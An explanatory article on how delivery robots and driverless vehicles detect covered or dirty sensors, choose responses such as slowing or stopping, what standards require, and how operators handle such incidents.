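If a lidar detects a post two metres ahead and the camera shows only a grey blur there, one of them is probably wrong. The two can be compared only where their fields of view overlap, and the comparison doesn't always show which one is wrong. A third sensor can help identify it, unless the same splash of mud has covered two of the three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

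Possenti and colleagues cite a system by Jin and others that uses radar as the reference for finding faults in camera and lidar data. This depends on the radar working, which is a reasonable assumption in an experiment where the researchers corrupt only the other two. On a robot, the radar would need its own check first. Sensors can also disagree when all of them are clean. For example, a lidar pulse may pass through a glass door whose frame and handle are clearly visible in the camera image.

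Comparing a sensor's data with the robot's own movement avoids part of this problem. If a delivery robot's wheels and gyroscope indicate that it has turned 90 degrees to the left, the street should have swung 90 degrees to the right in the lidar data. A gap caused by a parked van will have swung with the street, while a gap caused by mud on the lidar's window will still be at the same angle to the robot. A camera check can work the same way, and it improves on the simple test for constant regions because the software can calculate how far each part of the scene should have shifted.

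The comparison is less reliable when the wheels slip, and it again requires the robot to move. A robot parked on a sidewalk could make a short, slow turn before setting off, if a sensor that has already passed its own check shows there is room.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real blockages are rare compared with the number of times a robot checks for them, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this. Suppose a robot has one real blockage in every 1,000 hours of operation and checks for one every minute, which makes 60,000 checks. If the detector gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, there will be about six false alarms. If it finds 95% of real blockages, there will be 0.95 correct alarms on average. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

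0.95 / (0.95 + 6) ≈ 14%.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on how common blockages are. With the same detector in a muddy week with ten times as many blockages, 9.5 of 15.5 alarms would be genuine, or about 61%. Test collections can therefore give a false impression of this share. In the version of UHCTD used in the 2023 survey, about a quarter of the pictures showed tampering.

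One way to reduce false alarms is to require two positive checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive false positives is 1 in 100 million, so false alarms would fall from six to 0.0006 per 1,000 hours, and nearly every alarm would be genuine.

The second check adds a minute's delay, in which a delivery robot at 6.4 km/h covers about 107 metres and a car at 40 km/h covers 667 metres. It also lowers the chance of catching a cover at the first opportunity from 95% to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). Later checks will probably find a cover that stays on, but a hand over the lens for half a minute may go unreported. Checking every second would shorten the delay, but two pictures taken a second apart are so alike that the later one adds little information.

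The calculation's weakness is its assumption that errors in the two checks are independent. Low sun can shine into a camera for ten minutes, and fog can last all morning, so conditions that cause a false alarm at the first check will probably cause one at the second. Suppose conditions like these cause three of the six false alarms and random errors cause the other three. A second check would remove the random ones and confirm the rest. About 0.9 of the remaining 3.9 alarms, or 23%, would be genuine, whereas the simple calculation gave near-certainty.

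If a detector misses a thin film on a sensor at noon, it will probably miss it again a minute later. Fog may also cause many robots across a district to report blocked sensors at the same moment.

Software gives fewer false alarms when it checks for other causes of an apparent blockage, such as a change in lighting. Ma and colleagues' detector ignores apparent scene changes for a short time after a sudden jump in brightness. In clips with rapid brightness changes, it gave false alarms 21.7% of the time with this rule and 76.7% without it. A robot could also use its clock and heading to work out whether the sun was in front of the camera, or check a suspected blockage against the view from a camera facing the other way.

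Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many hours of recording. Ma and colleagues ran their detector on 9.09 hours of surveillance video without a false alarm. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the true rate is below 0.33 per hour, or 330 per 1,000 hours. To show that it was below the example's six per 1,000 hours, they would have needed about 500 hours without a false alarm.

### What the data can show about cause

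Operators who find a sensor covered will often want to know whether somebody did it on purpose. A useful clue is how quickly the obstruction appeared. Dust and road grime usually degrade the picture gradually over hours or days, while a sticker blocks it from one frame to the next. The last clear frames may also show a hand or a person close to the camera.

The outline of the cover can also help, since tape has straight sides and mud usually has an irregular outline. The tape is out of focus, so its edge will rarely look sharp in the picture, but the software can look for an edge that is straight and stays in one place. In lidar data the boundary may be more abrupt, with normal readings in one direction and none a degree or two away.

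Movement helps to distinguish dirt on the sensor from dirt in the air. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which adapts open-source driving software to building sites, notes that lidar echoes from airborne dust tend to be weak, scattered and short-lived. In one example, a lidar set to report the last echo of each pulse still detects traffic cones and a dummy behind a dense cloud thrown up by a vehicle. A solid cover would leave no later echo to report. Weak readings that disappear within seconds are probably caused by airborne dust. Readings that stay at the same angle relative to the sensor while the robot turns suggest that something is on the sensor's window.

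Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. A passing car can throw mud over a lens in an instant. An employee wiping the camera with a cloth produces a sudden change and a straight edge while standing close by. On a busy sidewalk, somebody is nearly always near the robot.

Another made-up example shows that a person's presence is weak evidence of a deliberate blockage. Suppose 200 of 210 blockages are accidental and 10 are deliberate. Somebody is close to the robot just before 9 of the deliberate ones and, because the sidewalk is busy, just before 60 of the accidental ones. Only 9 of these 69 blockages, or 13%, are deliberate. If all 9 began suddenly, and so did 12 of the 60 accidental ones, then 9 of the 21 blockages with both signs, or 43%, are deliberate. Software that classified all 21 as deliberate would be wrong more often than right.

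A recording of a hand pressing tape onto the lens is much stronger evidence, but it still shows only what the person did. The person might be a child playing, a resident who objects to being filmed, or a technician running a test. Ma and colleagues describe their detector's output as a signal for maintenance and "not evidence about people, behavior, or intent". A robot's report can likewise state that the front camera lost its view within one second at 14:32 and that a person was about a metre away, and let whoever investigates decide whether it was vandalism.

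The report is more useful if the robot saves the measurements that triggered the alarm. Ma and colleagues recommend recording the picture's brightness and detail, the clean baseline values they were compared with, and whether any rule for ignoring changes in light was active. An investigator can then find out, for example, that a turning van's headlights caused an alarm, even if the robot kept no video.

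### What rules and standards require

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires cars and other light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) to detect covered sensors. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the braking system must continuously detect malfunctions, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions". It must show the driver a warning light if it detects a malfunction or reduces its own performance below the standard's requirements.

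The standard doesn't specify how large a cover the system must detect or how soon the warning light must come on. Its braking tests are run with clean sensors and the warning light off, so a car can pass all of them without showing that it would detect mud on its radar.

The compliance date is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, announced a proposal to move both dates back by two years. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published. The proposal would also add procedures to verify that the system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. These could close the gap in the tests, depending on the details, because unplugging a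 sensor would show very little about whether the system can detect a smeared sensor window.

A warning light for a covered sensor is useful only if a driver can look at the road instead. In a driverless car, the warning has to reach the driving software, which then has to choose a response.

UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. These drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver remains available to take over. The regulation requires the system to check itself for failures and to confirm its performance at all times. For example, after the car starts, the system should have detected at least one object at or beyond the sensing range its maker has declared.

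This is a sensible test for a dirty window because it measures the sensor's range, which dirt reduces. However, it can't be completed on an empty road, and detecting a distant object in one direction doesn't show whether mud is blocking the view in another. The regulation also requires strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the sensing range.

The newer UN rules on automated driving systems, which also cover vehicles without a driver, rely more on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The maker has to show that the vehicle detects and handles faults that affect its driving, and an assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough. The maker can choose a check that suits the vehicle's sensors, but two makers may set quite different standards for what counts as a blocked lidar.

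Factory vehicles come under more specific requirements. Part 3 of IEC 61496, the international standard for equipment that protects people from machines by sensing them, deals with laser scanners. The 2018 edition covers dirt on the scanner's window and manual interference, including somebody covering it. The scanner must keep its stated ability to detect people or switch its output off so that the machine stops. The requirement applies to the safety scanner but not to an ordinary camera or navigation lidar on the same vehicle.

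FMVSS 127 and Regulation 157 are written for road vehicles, so they don't apply to sidewalk delivery robots. IEC 61496 applies only if the robot carries a safety scanner built to that standard. For most of these robots, the operator and the designer decide how large a smear the robot has to detect.

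## Choosing what the robot does when a sensor is covered

Once its software detects a covered sensor, a robot can carry on with its other sensors, slow down, avoid certain tasks or turns, move to a safer place, stop where it is, or cut the power to its motors. The later options interrupt the robot's work more, but they aren't always safer. A delivery robot that stops on a wide sidewalk is at worst in somebody's way, but a train may hit one that stops on a railway crossing.

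### Carrying on, slowing down and giving up tasks

It is reasonable for a robot with a covered sensor to carry on if its other sensors monitor the same space well enough. Suppose a leaf sticks to one of a delivery robot's twelve cameras, but two neighbouring cameras and a radar can still detect obstacles in that part of the sidewalk. Stopping would delay the delivery and obstruct the sidewalk, with little gain in safety.

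The danger is that the robot no longer has a backup sensor. Like BEVFusion with soiled cameras, it may drive normally until a second sensor gets dirty. It can probably finish a short trip, but it shouldn't start another until somebody has cleaned the camera.

Slowing down helps when a cover shortens the distance at which a robot can reliably detect things. The robot has to be able to stop within that distance. Its stopping distance is

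d = vt + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 5 mph (2.24 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.12 + 1.25 metres, or about 2.4 metres. These values are illustrative and don't describe a particular robot.

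Now suppose mud on the front lidar cuts the reliable view to 1.5 metres. Solving the equation for speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −1 + √7 ≈ 1.6 m/s

or a little over 3.5 mph. The robot loses about a quarter of its speed, which most customers would hardly notice. However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Highest safe speed with a 1.5 m view |
|---|---|
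| None | 1.6 m/s |
| Braking at 1 m/s², as on a slippery sidewalk | 1.3 m/s |
| Delay of 1 second | 1.2 m/s |
| A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

In the last row, the robot has to stop before the person reaches it. The basic formula assumes that the obstacle stays still, so it gives a speed much too high for a busy sidewalk. It also assumes that the software can determine how far the robot can reliably see. If blockage detection only indicates that the window is dirty, the designer has to choose a cautious distance in advance.

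If a cover completely blocks the view in one direction, the robot's safe speed in that direction is zero. Slowing down is also a poor choice for a car in a fast lane, because drivers behind may not expect a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h.

A robot with a covered sensor may still be able to do most of its work if it avoids actions that depend on that sensor. A delivery robot with its right side covered could continue straight ahead or turn left. A robot vacuum cleaner with a dirty cliff sensor could clean a room that has no stairs, and a warehouse vehicle could carry its current load to a bay but not lift another.

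They can also lead the robot into a dead end, such as a narrow path whose only exit is a right turn, so the software has to check the rest of the route before the robot continues. Even then, a cyclist can come from the covered side while the robot is going straight, so the designer needs another way to detect cross traffic.

### Moving to a safer place, stopping and cutting power

For a car on a fast road, the safest response is usually to leave the traffic before stopping. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, a vehicle that can't continue driving must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

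The covered sensor may be the one the car needs to check whether the next lane is free. Stopping in its current lane also requires a view of the road. At 100 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car travels about 110 metres before it stops, and it has to avoid hitting anything on the way with whatever sensors still work.

After the vehicle has stopped, the regulation also allows a person on board or at a distance to ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, though the driving system still steers. At that speed, with the same delay and braking, the vehicle can stop in about 1.2 metres, so it may be able to creep to the kerb even if it can detect obstacles only a very short distance ahead.

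Stopping on the spot suits slow sidewalk robots. Fortune (2025) reports that a Serve robot in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat that its software could not interpret. The delay probably had little effect on anyone except the customer. A robot with a covered front camera has even less information, and standing still gives people time to walk around it.

A railway crossing is different because a train can need more than a kilometre to stop. Before a robot drives onto the tracks, its software should check that there is room on the other side and that the sensors it needs to finish crossing are working. If something covers a sensor when the robot is halfway across, creeping forward with the remaining sensors is usually better than waiting. The same reasoning applies on a road crossing when the lights are about to change, though a person at the far kerb makes the decision harder.

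Hard braking can also hurt passengers. For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained people, the EU regulation limits horizontal acceleration in normal driving to 2.4 m/s² unless traffic rules specify otherwise, though higher acceleration may be justified in an emergency. A driverless bus that brakes at full force because of a smear on one camera may injure its passengers when nobody is in its path.

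Cutting the power to the motors is the most drastic option. It makes sense if the control software may be faulty or the machine has trapped somebody, because the motors can then no longer move the robot. If the only problem is a covered sensor, it is usually better to bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

Some robots need power to stay safe. Many legged robots use their motors to balance and may fall over without them, so they should sit or lie down before shutting down. A robot arm without brakes can sag, and a suction gripper may drop what it is holding. A wheeled robot can roll down a slope unless it has brakes that engage when the power goes off.

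### Who defines a safe stop

The minimal risk condition is the stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue. Several bodies define it, mostly for road vehicles. In the EU regulation, it is a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. Under that regulation, the vehicle may leave this state only after its own checks, or a person on board or remote, have confirmed that the cause is gone.

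In January 2020, the British standards body BSI defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June it had changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk, and its current definition, in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), keeps that weaker wording. The term therefore suggests a lower risk than the definition requires. BSI's examples show that the right way to stop depends on the vehicle. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt at once.

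SAE J3016, which defines the widely used levels of driving automation, also lets the minimal risk condition vary with the vehicle's failure and its surroundings. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises this flexibility. According to the essay, whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition depends on why it stopped there.

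If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best its driving system can do. The essay still counts this as a failure of the driving system, because it argues that people should expect a car in working order to reach the shoulder. If the driveshaft breaks or a blizzard blocks the road, however, even a perfect driving system could do no better.

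The distinction matters because a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver, while a level 3 system may rely on one. If "minimal risk condition" meant whatever a particular system could manage, any system that could stop the car would qualify as level 4. The essay concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

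Tape over a lidar resembles the deer strike. The road is still open and the wheels still work, but the car can't reach the shoulder because its driving system depended too much on one sensor. A manufacturer might object that the tape came from outside, like a blizzard, but a blizzard stops human drivers too.

The United Nations is working on similar rules under the name "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance doesn't specify where, but its examples include a traffic lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

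Manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). However, in an April paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stopped just past a blind bend because tape covered its lidar could then count as a success.

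Standard tests also concentrate on simple stops. The first part of ISO's standard on these manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for straight stops and stops within the lane. A car that can only stop in a straight line may leave its lane on a bend. Passing either test is little evidence that a car with a covered side sensor can reach the shoulder.

The EU regulation applies only to motor vehicles for carrying people or goods on roads, so designers of sidewalk robots have to work out their own version. A sensible one would have the robot move to the edge of the sidewalk, leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass, and stand still with its lights on. If the robot can't see well enough to reach the edge, it should stop where it is and call for help.

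### Stops that the planning software can't override

On a factory vehicle with a safety-rated laser scanner, the planning software cannot override some stops. The scanner's safety outputs connect to a circuit that controls the drive and brakes. The outputs stay on while the scanner is working and the zone around the vehicle is clear. When they go off, the circuit stops the vehicle. A broken wire should have the same effect, because the circuit stops the vehicle whenever the signal is missing.

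SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor safety scanner, describes the usual response to a dirty window, a warning followed by a stop. According to the manual, covering the dirt sensors at the base of the window has the same result, even if the window is clean. Strong light can also dazzle the scanner and turn off the affected outputs. The design allows some unnecessary stops so that the vehicle doesn't drive with a scanner that may miss people.

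The scanner is only one part of the protection. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, specifies how reliable each safety function must be according to the hazard, and some functions depend on the truck's brakes as well as its system for detecting people (TÜV Rheinland, 2021). A scanner that switches off in time therefore doesn't protect people if the brakes are worn out.

Chandra and colleagues apply the same principle to their remotely driven wheelchair. Its safety layer may stop the chair but can never start it, steer it or make it resume. In order of priority, the controls are an emergency stop button, the safety layer, the occupant's joystick and the remote helper. If the connection fails, the helper has to release a control and press it again before the chair will move. An error in the safety layer can therefore strand the occupant but can't drive the chair into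 a wall.

The prototype's motors could still keep running if the small computer that runs the safety layer froze while its output was switching them on. Certified safety equipment commonly guards against this with two channels that check each other, so that one stuck output isn't enough to keep the machine moving.

When a scanner gets dirty gradually, its early warning gives the planning software or the staff time to bring the vehicle to a cleaning point. A sudden cover gives no such warning, so the vehicle stops wherever it is, even in front of a fire exit or halfway through a door.

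### Redundancy and common-cause failure

A robot can safely carry on with a covered sensor only if its remaining sensors don't fail for the same reason. Suppose three sensors remain uncovered, and each misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only one obstacle in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that none of them can detect, the robot will miss about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as many, even though each sensor still misses only one in 100. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

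The Serve Robotics crash in Chicago on 22 March 2026 is an example of such a common-cause failure. Chief executive Ali Kashani told the GRASP Lab's source that Serve used a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's gaps. When one sensor failed, the others usually caught the failure. In Chicago, all three internal sensors failed at once, and the robot drove into the glass wall of a bus shelter.

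"Failed" could mean that the sensors broke down or that they worked normally but could not detect the glass. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) supports the second reading, because it records that all three sensor systems "failed to detect" the wall, and three unrelated breakdowns at the same moment would be very unlikely. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected the light and the reflections from the glass, though he said it was hard to know. He also noted that winter dirt makes bus shelters easier to detect and that rain can wash it off.

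Using sensors that work in different ways should help more than adding sensors of the same kind. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor for this purpose, since glass that lets light through still blocks sound. Serve also updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. The software uses the robot's location to make up for what its sensors may miss, but this helps only at shelters whose locations are in the software.

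The Coco robot that hit another shelter two days later shows that a human helper can miss the same things as the robot. The company denied that a sensor had malfunctioned, but a worker who relies on the robot's cameras also has trouble seeing poorly lit glass. The worker adds judgement, and perhaps some caution, but has no independent view of the scene.

Nobody had covered either robot's sensors before these crashes, but covers can defeat redundancy in much the same way. A bus driving through a puddle can splash every sensor on one side of a robot, and the tarp that people threw over the San Francisco security robot could have covered all of its sensors. When someone deliberately covers one sensor, a second is also much more likely to be covered, because the same person is still there. If two sensors lose their view within a minute, the software shouldn't assume the failures are unrelated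 and keep relying on a third.

Chandra and colleagues reported a more encouraging case, in which vibration on rough ground loosened the wiring of their prototype's motion sensor. The sensor delivered only 41 of 100 expected readings, but the lidar and cameras kept recording. The team did not take this as proof that the sensors were independent, because they all shared a power supply and a computer, and a fault in either could have stopped every sensor.

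### Easy to halt or dangerous to meet

A robot that always stops when in doubt is less likely to hit somebody than one that keeps moving, but it is also easier to halt, and anyone can put it out of service by covering a sensor.

An accident in Tallinn shows the danger of a robot continuing to move when its sensors are impaired. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that a Starship robot entered an intersection against a "no walk" signal during rush hour. A bus driver braked, and at least nine passengers were hurt. The robot hit the front of the bus and kept going. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for disorienting its sensors.

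Nothing covered the sensors in this case. If the company's explanation is right, the robot had unreliable information about a busy road and drove on anyway. The robot was light and moved at walking pace, but passengers were still injured when they fell as the bus braked, so designers can't assume that a small robot will do little harm. By contrast, ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026) shows the Serve robot staying put after it broke the glass. The EU requires road vehicles to aim to stop after an accident and to pass a check before resuming, which would also be a good rule for delivery robots.

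Stopped robots can also block the sidewalk. In the summer of 2026, a group of Coco robots clogged one in Chicago (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). The company said that several had changed their routes at once while leaving their station. Covered sensors were not the cause, but a row of robots waiting for someone to clean their cameras would take up as much room. A person in a wheelchair may not be able to go into the road to get past them, as a runner can.

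Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, and his colleague Ilia Shumailov considered the more serious possibility that someone might use a robot's caution against it. Their paper *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* is mainly about inputs designed to fool machine-learning software. They argue that detecting such an attack is much easier than building software that is immune to it. A robot should therefore treat a detected attack as an alarm and switch to a more cautious mode. For a car, this may mean coming safely to a stop.

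They also recognise that this advice has a drawback, because an image that makes one car stop could make many stop and cause chaos in a city. They call the deliberate version "stress jamming", in which an attacker fills an area with misleading inputs to force robots into degraded modes. They leave it to future research and report no experiment on how likely it is. Covering sensors is harder on this scale, because somebody has to reach each robot.

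People can already halt most of these robots by standing in front of them, which strengthens the case for stopping when a sensor is covered. A robot that ignored a covered camera would give up some safety and still be easy to halt, because it would have to stop for pedestrians. For someone trying to stop the robot, the main advantage of a cover is that it stays on after they leave, so the operator needs a quick way to clean the robot and return it to service.

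A simple calculation helps to show when stopping is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a robot which drives on will hurt somebody, *H* the cost of the injury and *C* the cost of stopping. The robot should stop if

pH > C

Suppose a stop costs $20 and an injury costs $1 million. The robot should then stop if the risk of injuring someone by moving is greater than one in 50,000. A robot with its front view covered could hardly show that the risk was lower near pedestrians. On a railway crossing, the cost of stopping, *C*, includes the danger from a train, so moving may be the better choice.

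The calculation doesn't account for who bears the losses. The company bears most of the loss from a stop, while a passer-by suffers the injury, so a company under pressure to deliver on time may set the threshold too high. The calculation also leaves out that more people may try covering a camera if they learn that it reliably stops a robot. But most people who test robots soon lose interest, and making the robots more dangerous would be a bad way to discourage the rest.

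False alarms are a better argument for keeping the robot moving, because a robot that stops at every shadow will constantly be in the way, and staff may start to ignore its warnings. But they support improving detection and slowing the robot briefly while the software checks again, rather than letting it drive at full speed with a sensor that may be covered.

The public also benefits from being able to stop a robot. A factory worker who sees a machine dragging someone can press an emergency stop button, but a passer-by who sees a delivery robot driving towards a toddler or blocking a fire engine may have no such button. Anderson and Shumailov suggest a standard hand signal for ordering a robot to go away. They also discuss making robots display their operator's name and a number, so that people can complain about a particular machine.

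A clearly marked stop button would be simpler than a hand signal and safer than leaving people to throw a jacket over the cameras. It would also let the software stop the robot in a controlled way and record exactly what happened. Pranksters would press it, but they can already stop the robot by stepping in front of it.

### Why a robot shouldn't fight back

Shumailov once tried to pass a food-delivery robot near the university in Berkeley. It suddenly accelerated and kept bumping into him until he stepped off the sidewalk, while the screen on its front showed a smile. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been an ordinary software fault. But he felt that the robot was attacking him, and he had no way to make it stop.

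A robot that moved towards a person who had covered its camera would deliberately create the same fear. It would also be moving with reduced vision, when the person's hand might still be on it or a child might be standing on the covered side. Pushing someone away or driving after them could cause far worse harm than a missed delivery.

The robot also can't reliably tell who deserves a defensive response that could injure them, because its data are weak evidence of intent. The operator can save the recording and decide later whether to call the police, and a mistaken police report is easier to correct than an injury.

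Threats carry a smaller risk of injury but can still make matters worse. If the robot calmly says that a camera is blocked, a passer-by will know what is wrong and may help. A siren or a threatening voice may frighten bystanders and entertain the person who covered the camera. Anderson and Shumailov warn that if a company's robots bump into pedestrians without apologising, the robots may be kicked over or even banned from sidewalks.

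They also propose that robots should back off from people who signal that a robot is invading their privacy or personal space. That is good advice when the robot can see behind it. If a sensor is covered, reversing may only endanger somebody else instead, so the robot should stay still unless a working sensor shows that the space behind it is clear.

Designers can build this restraint into the robot by borrowing the wheelchair's stop-only rule. The software that detects a cover or a hostile person could be allowed to slow or stop the robot, but not to choose a direction or start the motors. If the robot then needs to leave a road crossing, the ordinary planning software can plan a low-speed move with the sole goal of getting clear of traffic.

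## What the operator does after a robot reports a covered sensor

When a robot stops because something is covering a sensor, staff should confirm the alarm, protect passengers and bystanders, keep the robot still or move it out of the way, and speak to anyone nearby. They should then send someone to remove the cover, test the sensor, return the robot to service and record the incident. The order matters because if an operator asks a passer-by to peel off a sticker before locking the motors, the robot may regain its view and drive off while the person's hand is still on it.

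### Confirming the alarm

The remote assistant who receives the alarm should compare the blocked sensor with others that face the same way. If one front camera shows only grey and its neighbour shows the sidewalk, something is probably on the lens. If both turn grey at once, the cause may be fog or a cloth over the whole robot. The last clear pictures can help tell these causes apart.

Assistants who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms out of habit. Two signs of this are that assistants close alarms within a second or two and that robots report the same sensor again a few minutes later. One remedy is to let an assistant dismiss an alarm only when another sensor confirms that the space is clear.

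A covered camera also leaves a gap in the assistant's view. If the display keeps showing the last good frame, a crossing may look empty after a cyclist has entered it. The time stamp stops advancing, but a busy assistant can easily miss that. Blacking out the covered view and marking the hidden area on the screen would be safer.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants, who give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer and brake it in real time. When a camera is covered, advice is usually safer than remote driving because the driving software can still refuse to move if its lidar detects something the assistant can't see. A remote driver relies mainly on the camera images, which also arrive late. At 6 km/h, a robot travels about 0.8 metres during a half-second delay.

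Under the same rules, a company must tell the department the average and longest delays on this link and what data its assistants receive. It must also train and certify assistants for each type of request they handle. Covered sensors could reasonably be a separate type, for which assistants would practice on images with parts missing.

Staffing affects how long a robot waits. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a driverless-vehicle bill, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The committee did not know how many cars were running at a time. The analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise best with about five vehicles and can handle brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem.

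Those results apply to people who watch vehicles continuously. An assistant answers requests instead, so the results don't show that 70 is too few. The greater risk is that many requests arrive together. If a muddy storm triggered requests from 700 cars at once and each took three minutes to handle, 70 assistants would reach the last cars after 27 minutes.

### Passengers

Stopping a car protects the people outside it but may leave a passenger stuck. Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises the account Watson gave the San Francisco Chronicle in July. He said he thought his life was in danger, and that for about ten minutes he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car while the attackers shattered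 the windscreen.

Barmann mentions no covered sensor and doesn't explain why the car stayed where it was. The attackers may have been standing in its path, and driving software that stops for pedestrians will also stop for attackers. A covered sensor could also leave a passenger stuck during an attack. Somebody has to call the police and judge whether the car can safely leave.

The remote assistant should open a voice line to the passenger at once. The passenger needs to know why the car has stopped and whether help is coming, and can describe what is happening on the side the cameras can't see. If nobody is threatening the car, the assistant can send a replacement car and help the passenger choose a safe moment to get out.

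During an attack, the assistant should call the police while staying on the line. If the working sensors show a clear way out, the car can move off slowly, but it shouldn't push through people. The passenger must always be able to open the door from inside. Whether getting out is wise depends on where the attackers are, and the passenger may be able to judge that better than someone with only a partial view.

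The operator's response can fail if the passenger's call reaches a customer service worker who has no control over the car. Transfers, repeated questions about the car's location and long silences are signs of this. The company should connect such calls directly to someone who can move the car, sound its horn and contact the police.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a two-way communication link with passengers for failures or other conditions that put them in danger. It also requires a plan for what staff will do after a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for what. California allows operators 30 seconds to answer an emergency official but sets no time limit for answering a passenger over the link. A passenger under attack deserves a quick answer at least as much, so operators would do well to apply the 30-second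 limit to both.

### Keeping the robot still or moving it

The robot should stay where it is until someone has dealt with the cover, unless its position is dangerous. The assistant should lock the robot so that it can't start moving by itself if the tape flaps loose and briefly uncovers the camera. A robot that keeps starting and stopping with people around it is a sign that nobody has locked it.

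A robot on a railway crossing or in the way of a fire engine has to move sooner. The California DMV requires remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle and, if it has an override system, to let an emergency official move it. Companies must also publish a plan explaining how emergency crews can approach the vehicle, check whether it is driving itself, find any passengers and get it off the road.

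The crews have to be able to do this quickly. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, reports that a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it.

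A sidewalk robot is much easier to move, but its brakes may hold the wheels. If the assistant asks somebody to push it aside, the assistant has to tell them how heavy it is and release the brakes first. On a slope, it is better to leave the robot where it is and wait for staff.

### Speaking to the people nearby

Most people near a stopped robot have done nothing to it, so an assistant can begin with a neutral question over the loudspeaker, such as whether anyone can see something on the front camera. Asking this avoids accusing anyone, and it works equally well whether mud, a leaf or a sticker is covering the camera.

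Many people will help, as passers-by did with nearly all the stuck robots in Yu and colleagues' videos. The assistant should lock the motors before accepting an offer of help, and should ask people to remove only loose objects, such as a leaf or a plastic bag, because wiping a lens with a sleeve can scratch it. Nobody should have to step into the road to help.

If the person covered the sensor on purpose, the assistant can explain that the robot uses it to avoid people and ask them to remove the cover. If they refuse, the assistant should tell them how to complain. Complaints should go to someone who can answer questions about where the robots go and what they record, because an automatic reply will probably make an angry resident angrier. Several covered cameras on the same street may mean that the operator has left a complaint unanswered, or that the robots are in people's way there.

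An argument over a loudspeaker can draw a crowd, and there is little to gain from winning it. If the person becomes angry, the assistant should stop talking, keep the robot still and wait for staff.

The operator should call the police when somebody is in danger, when there is damage, or when the same person keeps doing it. The police and prosecutors decide whether the act was a crime. A child who holds a hand over a lens for ten seconds meets none of these conditions, but tape on a robotaxi in fast traffic may be dangerous the first time. Barmann reports that in 2025 San Francisco police arrested a man accused of repeatedly vandalising Waymos, after four documented incidents, and that he was facing a felony charge.

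The operator can record each small incident and act if a pattern appears, which addresses the objection that ignoring small incidents encourages larger ones. Recording them also takes fewer resources than a police visit for every sticker and is less likely to turn a prank into a confrontation.

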